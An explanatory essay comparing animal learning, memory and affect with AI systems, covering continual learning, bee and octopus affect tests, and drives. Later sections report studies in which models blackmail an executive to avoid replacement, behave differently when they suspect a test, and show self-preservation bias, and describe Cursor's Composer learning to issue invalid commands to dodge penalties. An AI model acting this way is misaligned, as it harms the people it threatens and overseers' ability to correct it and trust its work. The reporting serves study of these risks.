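In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo sent short bursts of pulses along a bundle of fibres into rabbits' hippocampus, a region important for memory. For hours afterwards, the receiving cells responded more strongly to signals from those fibres. Much of this strengthening depends on the NMDA receptors that also produce spikes in dendrites, because these receptors let calcium into the cell. A large rise in calcium strengthens the synapse, while a modest one tends to weaken it.

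Connections between neurons also form and disappear during learning. In 2009 researchers trained mice to reach through a slit for seeds and watched their motor cortex under a microscope. New dendritic spines, the small bumps that carry most excitatory synapses, appeared within an hour. Over the following days the mice lost older spines, so the total returned to about its original level.

Artificial networks normally keep the same connections throughout training. Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Intelligence*, built a network that splits, grows, connects and prunes its own groups of units. One version grew from 430,000 adjustable numbers to 1.86 million and classified 74% of small photographs correctly. A standard network less than half that size scored 90%.

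Brains also keep working on memories after an experience ends. During sleep and pauses in movement, cells in the hippocampus replay recent sequences of activity in compressed form, as *Time in mind* describes. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of activity that accompany replay while rats rested after training. These rats learned a maze more slowly than rats that were interrupted equally often outside the bursts.

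### Memory for a single event

Some abilities that people cite as convergent are forms of lifetime learning. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson tested whether scrub jays remember what they hid, where and when. The jays preferred wax worms to peanuts, but had learned over several trials that worms rot within about five days. Each bird then hid worms in one side of a sand-filled tray and peanuts in the other, five days apart, and came back four hours after the second visit. By then the worms had been hidden for either 4 or 124 hours, depending on which food the bird had hidden first.

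Before the test, the researchers removed all the food and replaced the sand so that the birds couldn't search by smell. Four of the five birds searched the worm side first when the worms would have been fresh, and all five searched the peanut side first when the worms would have rotted. Other jays, which had always found fresh worms, went to the worm side first after both delays, so the first group had not just forgotten where the worms were.

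Every tray was new, so the jays had to remember a single event. They could also draw new conclusions from such a memory when they learned more. *Time in mind* describes a later experiment in which jays hid crickets and only afterwards discovered that crickets rot sooner than earlier experience had taught them. The jays then avoided the crickets they had already hidden.

Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025) tried to repeat the 1998 result in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, but their findings were less clear. They gave the jays four trays, two of which the birds had never used. Only four of eleven jays completed the experiment. All four went first to the worm tray after a short delay, but only one went first to the nut tray after a long delay, as expected from guessing. The total number of searches shifted in the expected direction, but this is weak support with so few birds.

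Researchers also dispute what such tests measure. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, points out that someone can know what happened in Philadelphia on 4 July 1776 without remembering it. Likewise, a jay might keep an up-to-date record of its food without remembering hiding it. Zentall prefers to ask animals an unexpected question. He and a colleague taught pigeons to peck one colour if they had just been fed and another if they hadn't, then put that choice into the middle of a different task. The pigeons chose correctly over 66% of the time, and over 80% when the food, or its absence, had come as a surprise.

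Cuttlefish, which have no hippocampus, pass a version of the jay test. In *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, Schnell, Clayton and colleagues (2021) taught them that live shrimp became available again three hours after a meal, and prawn meat after one hour. Nearly all of them preferred the shrimp. The locations changed every day, so to choose well, a cuttlefish had to remember what it had eaten, where, and how long ago. Six young and six old animals learned to do this, and the old ones reached the required score sooner.

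Apes usually feature in this argument, but the evidence from them is weaker than that suggests. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* found that chimpanzees relied on associations with locations rather than what-where-when memory. Schnell and colleagues cite one study that found this kind of memory in great apes and another that didn't, along with evidence for it in rats, voles and zebrafish. If it is that common, vertebrates may have inherited much of it from a shared ancestor, which would leave two origins, one in vertebrates and one in cephalopods.

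### Why developers freeze the weights

According to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), simply continuing to train a network on new data usually works badly with current methods. The new data has either too much effect or too little. Developers who want to add a lot of new material therefore often retrain from random weights on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a language model.

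Companies also have practical reasons to keep a model's weights fixed while people use it. One set of weights can serve millions of people, and a company can test it before release. If every conversation changed the weights, the company would no longer be running the model it had tested, and one user's secrets might turn up in another's answers.

The best-known technical problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task ruins performance on an old one. Consider an invented network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both weights start at 0. In task A, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the correct output is 2. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct output is 0. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to its input, so training on A changes both weights equally and training on B changes only w₁.

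| Stage | w₁ | w₂ | Output on A (should be 2) | Output on B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After training on B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After A again | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| After B again | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Weights of 0 and 2 would solve both tasks, so the network is large enough. Training on B makes it forget A because both tasks use w₁ and the error on B does not include the damage to A. Alternating between the tasks fixes this because each round halves the remaining error on A.

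In 1995 James McClelland and two colleagues proposed that brains do something similar. In their theory, the hippocampus stores new events quickly and replays them over time, so that the cortex can learn them gradually, mixed with older material. Engineers often mix old examples into new training for the same reason, but this requires keeping the old data. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied a case at Bosch where machines produce too much data to keep. Over five years, a model for predicting maintenance had to handle 25 product configurations. Methods designed to limit forgetting cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives, including simply continuing to train the model.

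### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, even when forgetting old tasks doesn't matter. Dohare and colleagues, who include Sutton, showed this with a long series of easy tasks. In each task, the network learned to tell apart two categories of picture from a set of 1,000, which allows about half a million pairs. It might first learn to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. For each pair, it trained on 1,200 pictures and was tested on 200 others.

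The network got up to 88% right on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The later pairs were no harder, so the network had become worse at learning.

In another experiment the team added categories five at a time and kept training the network on all the old ones, so forgetting could not explain a drop in accuracy. At first the network beat one trained from scratch on the same categories, but it began to fall behind after 40 categories, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. The performance of a simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning collapsed after about 3 million steps, even when the floor never changed.

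Many units in these networks had gone silent or become near-copies of others. If a unit uses the common function that turns negative sums into zero, and its sum is negative for every input, it always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the error, so gradient descent doesn't change them.

The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, restarts the least useful units. It tracks how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

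new usefulness = 0.99 × old usefulness + 0.01 × |output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

Periodically, the unit with the lowest score gets new random incoming weights. Its outgoing weights are set to zero so that the change doesn't disturb what the network already does. In a layer of 512 units, restarting one unit about every 200 updates was enough. With this method, the network kept learning through 5,000 pairs, and the gap at 100 categories disappeared. A simple penalty on large weights also helped in many cases.

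These networks were small, and the problem may not arise over a few tasks. A language model goes through a handful of training stages, not thousands, so the experiments don't show that it would stop learning if its developers kept training it. Brains also become less flexible with age. A zebra finch that learns one song when young does not learn another as an adult.

### Learning from notes

A model with fixed weights can still adapt to whatever is in its current input, which is called in-context learning. But everything learned this way "vanishes when the conversation ends", as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* puts it. Developers work around this by having the model write notes and summaries, which software stores and later adds to the model's input. *When Memories Get Good* argues that this approach will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without any theoretical breakthrough,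 as models get better at writing notes and finding things in long inputs.

Such a system should solve the jays' problem easily. It could store "worms, left side, Monday 9 a.m." and a separate note on how fast worms rot, then combine them when someone asks where to look. If crickets turned out to rot sooner than recorded, correcting one note would change its answer about every cricket hidden earlier.

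Notes are less suited to skills. In a 2025 essay, Patel compared relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and giving the next pupil written instructions. Space in the model's input is also limited. A million word fragments, a large input by current standards, is about 750,000 English words. Vong and colleagues cite 2 to 7 million words a year for children, so that input would hold roughly six weeks to five months of what a child hears.

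In-context learning may be closer to training than it looks. Suppose a model sees pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow the rule y = wx, and has to predict y for a new x. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error gives w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ. The prediction is then

wx = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

A simplified attention step can calculate exactly this sum. It multiplies the new x by each earlier xᵢ and uses the product, xᵢx, to weight the corresponding yᵢ. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.2 and a new x of 3, both methods give 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proved a general version of this result and found that small transformers trained on such problems learned to do nearly the same thing.

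The proof concerns fitting straight lines and leaves out a normalising step that most real attention includes. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues found that putting examples in the input of a language model trained on ordinary text changed its predictions differently than training it on those examples by gradient descent. Even where the match is exact, the model never stores w, so it has to work w out again from the same examples the next time.

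### Weight updates during use

Researchers disagree about how much the lack of continual learning matters. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, consider it a major bottleneck. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said continual learning may be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, by Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, still described the field as treating continual learning largely as a matter of managing the contents of the model's input. Progress has also been hard to measure, because a model can score well without learning anything from experience. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) presents a benchmark that separates a model's initial ability from its improvement and checks whether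 the improvement survives when the environment changes.

Some widely used systems do update their weights from use. ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, described a recommendation system in 2022 that refreshes part of its model within minutes. The software company Cursor does it with language models for programmers. Its Tab model, which suggests the next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

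0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by speaking up only when p is above 25%. Cursor needs one and a half to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain add that most other providers release new models only every few months.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can adjust all its weights and release a new version as often as every five hours. Composer also learned bad habits from this training. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask questions instead of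 making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written.

Cursor's language models rely on learning from use, but they learn differently from an animal. Cursor pools feedback from many people into one set of weights and gives every user the same model. The leading general chatbots mostly store what they learn about a particular person as text.

### Which comparisons with animals this affects

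Inferences from animals to a model with fixed weights are weak when they depend on the individual's own past. In 2017 researchers let ravens trade bread for cheese with two people, one of whom traded fairly while the other took the bread and ate the cheese. A month later most of the ravens still preferred to trade with the fair person. A model with fixed weights can't become warier of someone who deceived it unless its input includes a record of the deception, and whoever runs the system can delete that record.

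Repetition can also form habits in animals. Rats that have learned to press a lever for food usually stop if the food later makes them ill, but after much longer training they tend to keep pressing. A model with fixed weights can have habits from its training, but answering the same question a million times won't give it a new one. Use can change a model's habits once developers train it on that use, as with Composer.

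Frozen weights affect reasoning within a single task much less. Betty the crow bent her wire within minutes, and a model can also try something, see the result and change its approach within one input. Models with frozen weights worked out the unfamiliar rules of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles this way. If crows and apes both reason by keeping several facts in mind at once, frozen weights are no reason to think a model can't do the same.

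Developers chose to freeze the weights, and they could let a model keep learning without redesigning the artificial unit or replacing gradient descent. The argument that AI will lack an animal's lasting personal history is therefore based on current products and may not hold as they change. A model that learned throughout its use might still have a history unlike an animal's, because its developers could merge the experience of millions of users, run many copies of the result, or restore last week's weights if they disliked what it had learned.

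## Behavioural tests for motivation and affect

Every species usually considered intelligent also has drives. Crows look for food, apes compete for rank, and octopuses hide from predators. Whether we should expect drives in intelligent machines depends on why intelligence and drives occur together in animals. Intelligent lineages may have evolved drives separately, because drives are useful to any intelligent animal. They may all have inherited drives from an ancestor that wasn't intelligent. Or intelligence may be impossible without drives. If these lineages inherited their drives, their example gives us no reason to expect drives in AI.

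Discussions of affect (states that are good or bad for their bearer and steer behaviour) often conflate three questions: whether a state steers behaviour, whether it works like an animal drive, and whether it is felt. Hunger, for example, makes an animal look for food. It grows as the body runs out of fuel, competes with thirst and fear, and lasts until the animal eats. It also feels unpleasant, at least to us. A phone that dims its screen when the battery runs low has a state that steers its behaviour, but that state is only slightly like hunger, and hardly anyone thinks the phone feels it.

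### How researchers test animals

Animals can't describe their states, so researchers infer them from behaviour.

| Test | What researchers do | What a positive result suggests | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement bias | Teach an animal that one cue means a good outcome and another a worse one, improve or worsen its state, then show it a cue in between | A mood that colours its expectations | A change in appetite, alertness or generalisation |
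| Trade-off | Offer a reward that comes with something harmful, and vary either one | The animal weighs harm against reward | A weighing process without any feeling |
| Wound-tending | Irritate one part of the body and see whether the animal guards or rubs it | More than a quick withdrawal | A local reflex |
| Place preference | Pair a place with a treatment, then let the animal choose where to go | The treatment was good or bad enough to change later choices | Learning without any feeling |
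| Play | Provide something to do that brings no food or other benefit | The activity is its own reward | Exploration or misdirected foraging |

*"Bedside-to-Bench" Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* reports that rodents later avoid a chamber where they received an irritating injection, and that some painkillers prevent this. No single test is enough to establish pain. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* presents criteria that combine several kinds of evidence, including later protective behaviour and a willingness to give something up for relief.

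### Optimistic and pessimistic bees

A honeybee has about a million neurons, fewer than 1% of a goldcrest's, so bees are a good test of whether affect requires a large brain. In *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*, Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011) taught harnessed bees that one mixture of two odours came with sugar water and the reverse mixture came with bitter quinine or weaker sugar water. They then shook half of the bees for 60 seconds, to imitate a predator breaking into the nest, and tested 78 shaken and 69 undisturbed bees on both mixtures and on three in between.

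Shaken bees were less likely to extend their mouthparts for the worse mixture and for the new one closest to it. They responded normally to the rewarded mixture, so they hadn't simply lost their appetite. In a separate group of bees, shaking roughly halved the dopamine in the body fluid and cut serotonin by two-thirds.

Bateson and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts this kind of pessimism as a sign of anxiety in dogs or rats should accept it in bees, though they make no claim about feelings. One could also be consistent by trusting the test less in dogs. The largest effect in bees was on the mixture they had learned to avoid, not on an ambiguous one, so shaking may instead have made them more alert and therefore better at telling the odours apart. Baciadonna, Macri and colleagues (2026) leave this possibility open in *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*.

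In 2016 Cwyn Solvi and colleagues reported the opposite bias in bumblebees. The bees learned, for example, that a green card on the left marked sugar water and a blue card on the right marked plain water. Before a test with a card of intermediate colour and position, half of them received an unexpected drop of strong sugar water. These bees approached the ambiguous card sooner than the others, and they also recovered faster from a simulated predator attack. A drug that blocks dopamine removed both effects.

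*Do Insects Have Emotions?* objects that a taste of sugar might simply make a bee keener to forage. Strang and Muth offered a different explanation in *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*. Animals that learn to tell a rewarded colour from a similar unrewarded one often come to prefer colours slightly further from the unrewarded one. They found that a surprise reward weakened this shift. Bees given the surprise reward responded more to an ambiguous colour but less to an entirely new one, whereas a generally optimistic bee should have responded more to both. When the training prevented the shift, the surprise reward made no difference.

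Later experiments measured choice instead of speed. Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024), in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward*, trained bumblebees to go to one chamber for a high reward and another for a low one, depending on the colour they saw. Stressed bees chose the high-reward chamber less often when the colour was ambiguous. *Shared feelings?* describes a maze experiment with 48 bees per group, in which bees chose the high-reward side more often after a surprise reward. General excitement can't easily explain which way a bee turns, but a change in how the bee generalises still might.

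*The exploration of consciousness in insects* argues that motivation is itself a mental state, so sceptics who invoke it only replace one emotion-related explanation with another. This answers someone who thinks bees act only by reflex. But a brief appetite for sugar is much less than a mood, and the judgement-bias tests don't clearly distinguish the two.

In another test of bumblebees, in 2022, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let them choose between unheated feeders and feeders heated to 55°C. The bees avoided the heated feeders when the unheated ones held strong sugar water. They used the heated feeders more as the sugar water in the unheated ones became weaker, which would not happen if the avoidance were a fixed reflex.

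The same year, Samadi Galpayage Dona and colleagues gave 45 bumblebees a clear path to food with small wooden balls on either side. Individual bees left the path and rolled balls between 1 and 117 times, although they got nothing for it. Other bees later preferred the colour of a chamber where they had found movable balls. Ball rolling fits the usual criteria for play, which are that the behaviour is voluntary, repeated and of no immediate use, and that the animal is healthy and relaxed. *Object Play as a Positive Emotional State Indicator for Farmed Spotted Paca* applies the same criteria to a large rodent. Rolling balls may still be practice for handling flowers, but that would not rule out the bees finding it rewarding.

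### Crows and octopuses

In 2019 Dakota McCoy and colleagues tested whether New Caledonian crows are more optimistic after using tools. The crows learned that a box on one side of a table held a large piece of food and a box on the other side held a small one. The researchers then put a box in the middle and timed how long each bird took to approach it. Crows approached sooner after using a tool to get food than after getting it without one. Extra effort without a tool did not have this effect. The crows may enjoy using tools, which would help explain why they do it so often. But speed is an ambiguous measure in crows, as it is in bees.

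In a 2021 study, Robyn Crook let each octopus show which chamber of a box it preferred, then injected dilute acid into one arm and confined the animal to that chamber. Afterwards the octopuses avoided it, while octopuses injected with salt water did not. In another test, octopuses injected with acid received a local anaesthetic in a chamber they had not liked, and they came to prefer it. The anaesthetic did not have this effect on uninjured octopuses, so the injected ones seem to have preferred the chamber because of the relief. Octopuses injected with acid also groomed the injection site throughout the 20-minute session, scraping away skin with their beaks, and stopped after the anaesthetic.

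A reflex in the arm could explain the grooming but not the change in where the animals chose to go. *Designing Brains for Pain*, published before Crook's experiment, argued from anatomy that octopuses don't feel pain. It reviews evidence that octopuses still swim away from harmful stimuli, and still learn from electric shocks, after losing a brain system that might have produced pain. If these responses involve pain, several regions would have to produce it separately, which the paper argues is unlikely. This is a reason to doubt that octopuses feel pain, but a weaker one if an animal with a widely distributed nervous system can also have distributed pain.

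Animals not known for intelligence also tend their wounds. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, found that crabs with acid in one leg rubbed the leg, held it off the floor and sometimes shed it. Morphine didn't reduce these reactions, perhaps because it doesn't act as a painkiller in crabs.

### The case for inheritance

If bees and crabs have something like affect, it could evolve without a large brain. Chemical evidence also suggests this. Bees, octopuses and vertebrates all use dopamine and serotonin, so their common ancestor almost certainly did too. At least 30 families of neuropeptides, another kind of chemical signal, also go back to that ancestor (Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*).

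Dopamine and serotonin change how a whole animal behaves, even a very simple one. The roundworm *C. elegans* slows down when it reaches food. Dopamine causes this slowing in well-fed worms, and serotonin causes a stronger slowing in worms that have gone without food. Baciadonna and colleagues describe how crayfish that have received electric shocks avoid the brightly lit arms of a maze. An injection of serotonin produces the same avoidance, and a drug that treats anxiety in humans eliminates it.

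Shared molecules don't prove that animals inherited their motivational and affective states from a common ancestor. In fruit flies, dopamine neurons signal both reward and punishment. In honeybees, dopamine signals punishment, while reward depends mainly on octopamine. Some lineages may therefore have evolved similar states separately, using the same inherited molecules.

The presence of drives in every intelligent animal is weak evidence about whether AI systems have them. Nearly every animal that moves about has to approach some things and avoid others, so learning that an animal is intelligent hardly changes how likely it is to have drives. Crows, apes and octopuses are not independent evidence that intelligence requires drives, just as they are not independent evidence that it requires neurons. An intelligent animal without drives would be far more informative, but nobody has found one.

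More specific drives vary between species, such as the attachment to companions that apes have and octopuses lack. These differences correspond much more closely to how the animals live than to how intelligent they are.

### Whether intelligence needs drives

In 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter bred mice whose dopamine neurons could not make dopamine. The mice barely moved, stopped eating and died within weeks unless they received a replacement drug. Such a mouse would not act on anything it could work out, so animal intelligence seems to need motivation to be useful.

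A system that chooses needs some way to rank its options, but ranking does not require anything like an animal's drives. AlphaZero ranks chess moves without hunger, fear or a wish to continue existing after the game. Williams (2026) points out in *Do bots feel bad?* that a human player can also stay calm while following the changing value of a position.

Curiosity is more likely to be necessary for intelligence. A learner that has to collect its own experience benefits from seeking out what it can't yet predict, which may be why such different animals play. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues rewarded a simulated player of *Super Mario Bros.* only for reaching situations it predicted badly, and it learned to cross about 30% of the first level. Developers may have to give something similar to robots that need to explore. A language model needs it less during pretraining, because developers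 choose its text.

### Drives without natural selection

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American) that AI has no reason to share our drive to survive or dominate. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and primates also used their intelligence to rise in rank. AI systems did not evolve this way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They add that even in animals, intelligence does not always come with a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live mostly alone.

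The elephants and orangutans are good evidence about dominance but not about survival, since both species avoid death as persistently as chimpanzees do. The argument also assumes that AI could get such drives only from a history like ours. It leaves out selection by developers and users, which could favour obedience or less desirable traits.

Instrumental convergence can produce the same behaviour without an evolutionary history, because staying on and having resources help with almost any goal. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta Magazine (*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, 2026) that an intelligent agent able to set subgoals will realise "it needs to survive in order to achieve the goals we gave it".

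A simple case shows the logic. Suppose a machine can reach any of k outcomes if it stays on, and only one if it lets someone switch it off. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one it most wants, the chance that it prefers to stay on is

k / (k + 1)

or 90% for nine outcomes and 99% for ninety-nine. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021.

The assumption about goals is the weak point. Developers don't choose goals at random, and a model they successfully train to accept shutdown is one of the exceptions. To resist shutdown, a machine must also have goals that depend on what happens afterward, plan well enough to account for the shutdown's effect on those goals, and have some means of resisting.

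A third possible source of self-preserving behaviour is the human text a model is trained on. *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* (Boudry, 2026) opens with the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which the computer HAL 9000 pleads for its life as an astronaut shuts it down. A language model could imitate HAL without having an evolved drive or a long-term plan.

These routes predict resistance under different conditions:

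| Source of the behaviour | When a model should resist replacement |
|---|---|
| A survival drive like an animal's | Whenever something threatens it, even if it has nothing left to do |
| Instrumental reasoning | When its task would otherwise go unfinished, but not when a successor would do the task equally well |
| Imitation of human text | When the situation resembles one in which a person or fictional machine would resist |

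### Models that face replacement

In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 leading models control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that an executive who plans to replace it is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs when its goal conflicted with the company's new direction. The models hardly ever used blackmail when they faced neither a threat nor a conflict of goals.

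In some versions, the model read that its successor would pursue the same goal, which left little instrumental reason to resist replacement. Many models still used blackmail, perhaps because they doubted the emails. In another version, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in about 7% of the runs where it wrote that it was probably in a test.

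These results show that models sometimes act to preserve themselves, but not that they have an animal-like drive to do so. The scenario resembles a thriller plot, with a secret, a deadline and one obvious way out. Other tests steer the model even more strongly toward self-preservation. Hinton concluded that models "want to survive like we do" from a case in which, Quanta Magazine reports, the chatbot was instructed to pursue its goal at all costs and told how it might copy itself to another server.

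*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a role-swap test. A model sees performance figures for a system in use and a better candidate, then decides whether to replace the current system. It answers once as the current system, once as the candidate, and once as a neutral judge. The figures stay the same, so any consistent difference between its answers must come from the role. The candidate is also better at the job, which removes the usual instrumental reason to resist replacement. Even so, a bias towards the current system could come from human text, in which people often defend their own jobs.

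### Emotion representations in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for the internal causes of such behaviour. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, without using the word itself. They recorded the model's internal numbers for each set of stories and subtracted the average across emotions, which left a pattern for each emotion. They could then measure these patterns in other texts, or "steer" the model by adding a pattern to its internal numbers as it worked.

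The patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, they changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous. Steering also changed which activities the model said it preferred. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. On the usual form of that scale, an option that had won half its comparisons would then win about 77%. Steering with "hostile" lowered scores by 303 points, which would reduce the same option to about 15%.

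Sofroniew and colleagues then ran a variant of the blackmail scenario on an early version of the model, because the final one recognised the test too often. The early version chose blackmail in 22% of runs without steering, 72% when steered slightly towards "desperate", and none when steered equally strongly towards "calm". Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so a simple scale from good to bad can't explain the results.

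This is strong evidence that the patterns steer behaviour, but they only weakly resemble animal emotions. A frightened animal stays frightened for a while, whereas these patterns mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. The model also uses the same patterns for its own character, for the user and for people in stories. Sofroniew and colleagues trace the patterns largely to pretraining, where predicting what a character will do next often depends on the character's mood. Later training changed how strongly the patterns responded, making the model's character gloomier and less exuberant.

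*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) suggests that better evidence of a model's own affect would require a state that tracks what has happened to the system itself, in a way that the emotion concepts in its training text could not fully explain.

### Pain, pleasure and choice in models

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) adapted the trade-off test for language models. The models played a game for points in which the prompt said some choices would bring them pain or pleasure. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, switched from collecting points to avoiding pain or seeking pleasure in at least one version, once the stated intensity passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at any intensity.

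The bees in the heated-feeder experiment were exposed to real heat, whereas these models only read that something would hurt. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) examined the internals of one model playing such a game and could distinguish pain from pleasure perfectly from its first layers. These layers are early enough that the prompt's wording could be enough to explain the result. The same internal difference also correlated with the model's decisions, so the model was using the information.

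Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, came closer to the octopus experiment. A model wrote several passages about each of two "zones" with meaningless names. The researchers then had it reread the text while they steered it towards a good or bad state during the passages about one zone. They turned the steering off before the model chose a zone. The words were identical in every condition, so the steering could affect the choice only through intermediate results that the model had stored while reading. They measured

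effect = ln(p₁/p₂) with steering − ln(p₁/p₂) without it

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of choosing the steered and unsteered zones. An effect of 0.7 doubles the odds of choosing the steered zone.

In five of seven models, choices reliably followed the hidden state, and stronger steering had a larger effect. Steering in random directions did very little. But the effect was about as large when the passages described someone else's visit, and the models also changed their predictions of what other people would choose. They seem to have stored something like "this zone is good" rather than a record of having felt good there.

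Berg and Kaiser also compared versions of one model from different stages of training. The effect was nearly absent after pretraining and emerged mainly when developers trained the model to favour some answers over others. Human text may therefore supply the concepts of good and bad states, while later training gives those states more influence over choices. If so, something in an AI system's history might produce motivation.

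Williams pointed out that three leading studies of affect in models, including the one by Sofroniew and colleagues, never tested whether a model acts to change its own state, as a person with a headache takes a painkiller. Berg and Kaiser later tested this in one model by giving it tools to control its own steering. The model regularly removed negative steering, and did so more often when the steering was stronger. It removed random changes less often. It did not seek out positive steering, whereas rats will repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains.

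### Whether any of it is felt

Behaviour is weaker evidence of feeling in a language model than in an octopus, even when both pass the same test. A model is trained on many descriptions of pain, so we'd expect it to act as if pain were bad whether or not it felt anything. This explanation doesn't apply to the octopus that scraped at its arm. Steering experiments change the model's internal activations rather than relying only on what it says, but the activation patterns they use also come from text about emotions.

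Sinmez and colleagues don't count a mechanism as sufficient evidence of feeling in animals if engineers could build it into an artificial system without independent evidence that the system has experiences. Almost everything in the animal tests fails this standard, including learning to avoid a place and weighing harm against reward. For mammals, we can still rely on how much their brains have in common with ours. That support is weaker for octopuses and bees, and language models have no biological kinship with us.

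A robot that had never learned from human descriptions of pain would be a more informative case. If it began to protect a damaged part and give up rewards for relief without being trained to do either, imitation could not be the reason. This would be good evidence that something in the robot works like an animal's pain. Philosophers disagree about whether the right organisation is enough for feeling or a living body is required, so whether the robot felt pain would remain an open question.
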